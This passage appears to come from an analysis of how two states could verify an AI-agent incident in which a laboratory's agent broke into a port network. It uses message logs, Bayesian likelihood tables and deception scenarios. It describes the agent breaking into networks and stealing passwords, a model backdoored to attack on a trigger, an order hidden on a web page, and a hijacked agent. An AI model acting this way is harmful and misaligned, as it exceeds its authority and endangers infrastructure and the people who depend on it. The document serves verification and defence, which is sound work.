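| 8 | B | Root of the port's log attached. Open your records for these 40 moments. |
| 10 | A | Forty records attached, with proofs. This agent can take over an ordinary company network without help. Replace every password it could have seen. Next message at hour 18. |
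| 18 | A | The agent's instructions attached. Sunday's root covers them. Next message at hour 24. |
| 24 | A | The agent also entered a port network in State D on Monday morning. D agrees that you may question the operator directly. |
| 26 | B | The operator in D confirms this. We ask to watch a rerun of the agent's transcript. |
| 34 | A | Rerun complete, with two engineers from your embassy present. The result is consistent with the transcript. |
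| 40 | A | Your engineers have seen the servers disconnected. The laboratory's limit on outgoing traffic would have stopped a full copy from leaving over the network. |
| 48 | B | We have ended the naval alert. The port will keep your nine addresses blocked. We propose a joint review in two weeks. |

B had seen all nine addresses by hour 1 but named only two, to find out whether A could supply the rest. A sent the root of its log before it knew which moments B would choose.

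At the start, B's analysts put the chance of an accident at 20%, or odds of 0.25. They also made their own estimates of the likelihood ratios below, which compare an accident with an attack ordered by A.

| Fact | Question it answers | How B checks it | What it costs A | Ratio | Belief in an accident afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine addresses | What should the port block? | Its own logs | B learns how well A can trace the agent | 1 | 20% |
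| President's public denial | Did A order it? | It cannot | Her reputation, if the denial is false | 1.2 | 23% |
| Forty log records | Did A's laboratory run the agent? | Its own logs and the root | The commands the agent used | 1 | 23% |
| What the agent can do | How strong must the defences be? | Partly, from what it did in the port | One fact about an unreleased model | 1 | 23% |
| The agent's instructions | What did the laboratory ask for? | Sunday's root, which B had saved | The subject of the research | 4 | 55% |
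| The break-in in State D | Was B the only target? | It asks the operator in D | A second angry government | 5 | 86% |
| The rerun | Did those instructions lead to the attack? | Its engineers watch | A visit, though the weights stay in the building | 3 | 95% |
| Disconnected servers and the traffic limit | Could the agent start again? | A visit, and the limit's records | The number of chips in the room | 1 | 95% |

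The whole calculation is

0.25 × 1.2 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 18

and odds of 18 to 1 are a probability of 95%. If B had started at 5%, it would have reached only 79%.

By hour 10, A has answered promptly and every log record has matched, yet B's belief in an accident has risen by only three points. The pressure to retaliate may be greatest in those first ten hours. The early facts still help B because they let the port defend itself, and once the port has blocked the intruder, B's government has less reason to hurry. B also knows from the preparations that instructions covered by Sunday's root should exist, so it can decide to wait for them.

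### Where the ratios come from, and when to multiply them

B's analysts think A could produce suitable pre-attack instructions in 80% of accidents and 20% of deliberate attacks, which gives the ratio of 4. They expect a break-in at a second port in 60% of accidents, since an agent looking for port data might well try more than one. They expect one in only 12% of deliberate attacks, since a government attacking B would seldom bother to attack a neutral port as well. For the rerun, they use 90% for accidents and 30% for deliberate attacks.

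B can multiply these ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent. The records in State D are nearly independent, because a technician at A's laboratory could not alter them. The rerun is not, because it uses the same instructions that B has already counted. The 30% is therefore the analysts' estimate of how often a guilty government *that had already planted innocent instructions* would also pass the rerun.

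Ignoring this can cause a large error. Suppose A had instead sent the instructions, the research plan and the manager's emails, all from the same server. If B gave each a ratio of 4 and multiplied the ratios, its belief would rise from 23% to 95%. If the right ratio for the three together is 4.5, its belief should rise only to 57%.

By the same estimates, an innocent A could provide all three strong items in only 43% of accidents (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9). In the rest, at least one would be missing because the laboratory kept poor records, the agent attacked only one port, or the rerun failed for technical reasons. A suspicious receiver therefore shouldn't treat a missing item as proof that A is lying.

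### If State A is lying

Suppose instead that A's intelligence service ordered the attack and, on Tuesday morning, invented the story about container research. The addresses, log records and disconnected servers would all pass B's checks, because they are real. But A has no innocent instructions from Sunday. If A claims to have lost them, B's belief in an accident should fall from 23% to 7%, because missing instructions are a quarter as likely after an accident (20%) as after an attack (80%). If there is also no second victim, it should fall to about 3%. If A forges the instructions, they will not match the root that B saved on Sunday, and that mismatch is close to proof that A lied.

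A government that prepared its lie better could record innocent instructions on Sunday, break into a port in State D for cover, and train the model beforehand to attack B's port whenever anyone asks about containers. The analysts estimate that a guilty government would pass all three of the stronger checks in about 0.7% of deliberate attacks (0.2 × 0.12 × 0.3). If A passed them, B would end the week 95% confident in a false account.

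B's engineers could also test for the special training by running the model 50 times from the same instructions with different random seeds. An ordinary agent should try various ports, so one that attacked B's port almost every time would be suspicious. The port might just be the busiest or the worst defended, so the engineers should run the same test, for comparison, on a version of the model that the laboratory registered months earlier. An order hidden on a web page that the agent was certain to read would be harder to find. The full transcript should show the agent reading it, but inspectors who saw only selected passages could miss it.

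### If a third state planted the evidence

In another version, State C wants A and B to fight. Its hackers steal a researcher's password at A's laboratory, log in on Monday at 21:52, and tell the agent that A's defence ministry wants the cranes stopped. The logs at both ends match, and the rerun passes, because the agent did receive that instruction. If A is honest, it then opens its own records and finds in them an order that its ministry never gave.

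A's officials should send B the order along with the login record, which shows a connection through a rented machine in State D. They will be tempted to delete the order, but then A's records would no longer match the hourly root, and B would catch A lying even though A was innocent.

Suppose B initially assigns a 70% probability to an attack ordered by A, 20% to an accident and 10% to a hijacking by C. It would expect to find a record of a suspicious foreign login, fixed in a root before B's first message, in 10% of attacks by A (as a prepared cover), 5% of accidents and 80% of hijackings by C. Later, the company in D that rents out the machine confirms that somebody in C controlled it. B would expect such confirmation in 40% of hijackings by C and 2% of the other cases.

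| | A ordered it | Accident | C hijacked the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| After the login record | 44% | 6% | 50% |
| After the company's records | 4% | 1% | 95% |

The login record alone leaves A and C almost level. The company's records settle the matter because neither A nor B holds them, but obtaining them may take weeks, far longer than the 48 hours.

C could also run a stolen copy of the model on machines it had rented in A. A's laboratory would then search its logs, find nothing and truthfully report that its agent was not involved. If B later identified the model from its planted answers to secret questions, that report would look like a lie. A would be far more believable if it had reported the theft of the weights when it happened. The possibility of a stolen copy is another reason for A to word its first message narrowly, as in "We have found no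 matching activity in this laboratory's logs."

| Check | A lies, with a story invented afterwards | A lies, with a prepared story | C hijacks the laboratory's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses and log records | Does not catch it | Does not catch it | Points to A |
| Instructions and earlier roots | Catches it | Does not catch it | Catches an order added to the log afterwards, but not one the agent received |
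| A second victim | Weak sign, because there is none | Does not catch it if A attacked one for cover | Little help |
| Rerun of the transcript | Catches altered instructions, unless A refuses the test | May catch it if repeated with many seeds | Does not catch it |
| Login records in hourly roots | Little help | Little help, since A can plant them early | Raises suspicion of C |
| Records held in a neutral country | Little help | Could reveal an order sent through that country | The best chance of catching it |

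### Misuse, leaks and disbelief

A channel can fail even when every message on it is true, because one government might send so many trivial notices that the other stops reading them carefully. If 60 arrive in a day and each takes 20 minutes to assess, they occupy one officer for 20 hours, and an important notice may be among the last read. The sender could be doing this deliberately, or its officials could be reporting everything to avoid blame. Either way, the sign is that the number of notices rises while the share that leads to any action falls. The two sides could move small incidents to a weekly digest and keep the urgent line for those that require the receiver to act that day. The digest would also preserve the collection of cases that 玉渊谭天 considers necessary for learning how the risks develop.

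A receiver can also use an incident to gather intelligence. Its engineers have good reason to ask which passwords the agent stole, but much less reason to ask how many chips trained it. Other signs of intelligence gathering are questions about companies that had no part in the incident and an increase in questions after the attack is over. The simplest protection is a rule that the receiver must say which decision each question would help with. The sender can also ask the same question in return, since a government that will not reveal its own training methods will find it hard to complain when its rival refuses.

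Either side may leak a message to the press, perhaps to embarrass the other or look firm at home. The first sign is often a news story that repeats the wording of a notice. The company may then stop handing over records, and both leaders may feel forced to take positions before they have the evidence. Officials should write each notice on the assumption that a newspaper will print it. They can send a commitment in place of the laboratory's name, and the two governments can agree beforehand on what both will tell reporters, such as "Our technical desks are in contact about an incident."

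An unrelated dispute could close the line, and an unanswered weekly test message would be an early sign of that. Kimmel recalls that China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and the climate after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. But Godek and Elmgren are more hopeful. Citing consultations between the United States and China on military safety at sea, they argue that such talks can last if they are regular, narrow in scope and useful to both sides.

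The hardest failure to repair is when the experts agree but their leaders do not believe them. In the port case, B's engineers might report 95% confidence that it was an accident while the president keeps calling it an attack. Signs include public statements that contradict the technical findings and crisis meetings that leave out the technical desk. This failure is likely in both Washington and Beijing because the technical experts do not make the decisions. To reduce the risk, leaders could take part in at least one rehearsal and write down beforehand what evidence would change their minds. A senior official the leader trusts could also watch the rerun with the engineers.

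Leaders may have good reasons to disagree with the engineers, since they see intelligence that the engineers do not. B's president might have an intercepted call in which an officer in A boasts about the port. The analysts can treat the call as further evidence. If such a boast is six times as likely after an attack as after an accident, it cuts the odds of an accident from 18:1 to 3:1, so an accident remains 75% likely. But if State C could have faked the call, the analysts need to test the recording before the president relies on it.
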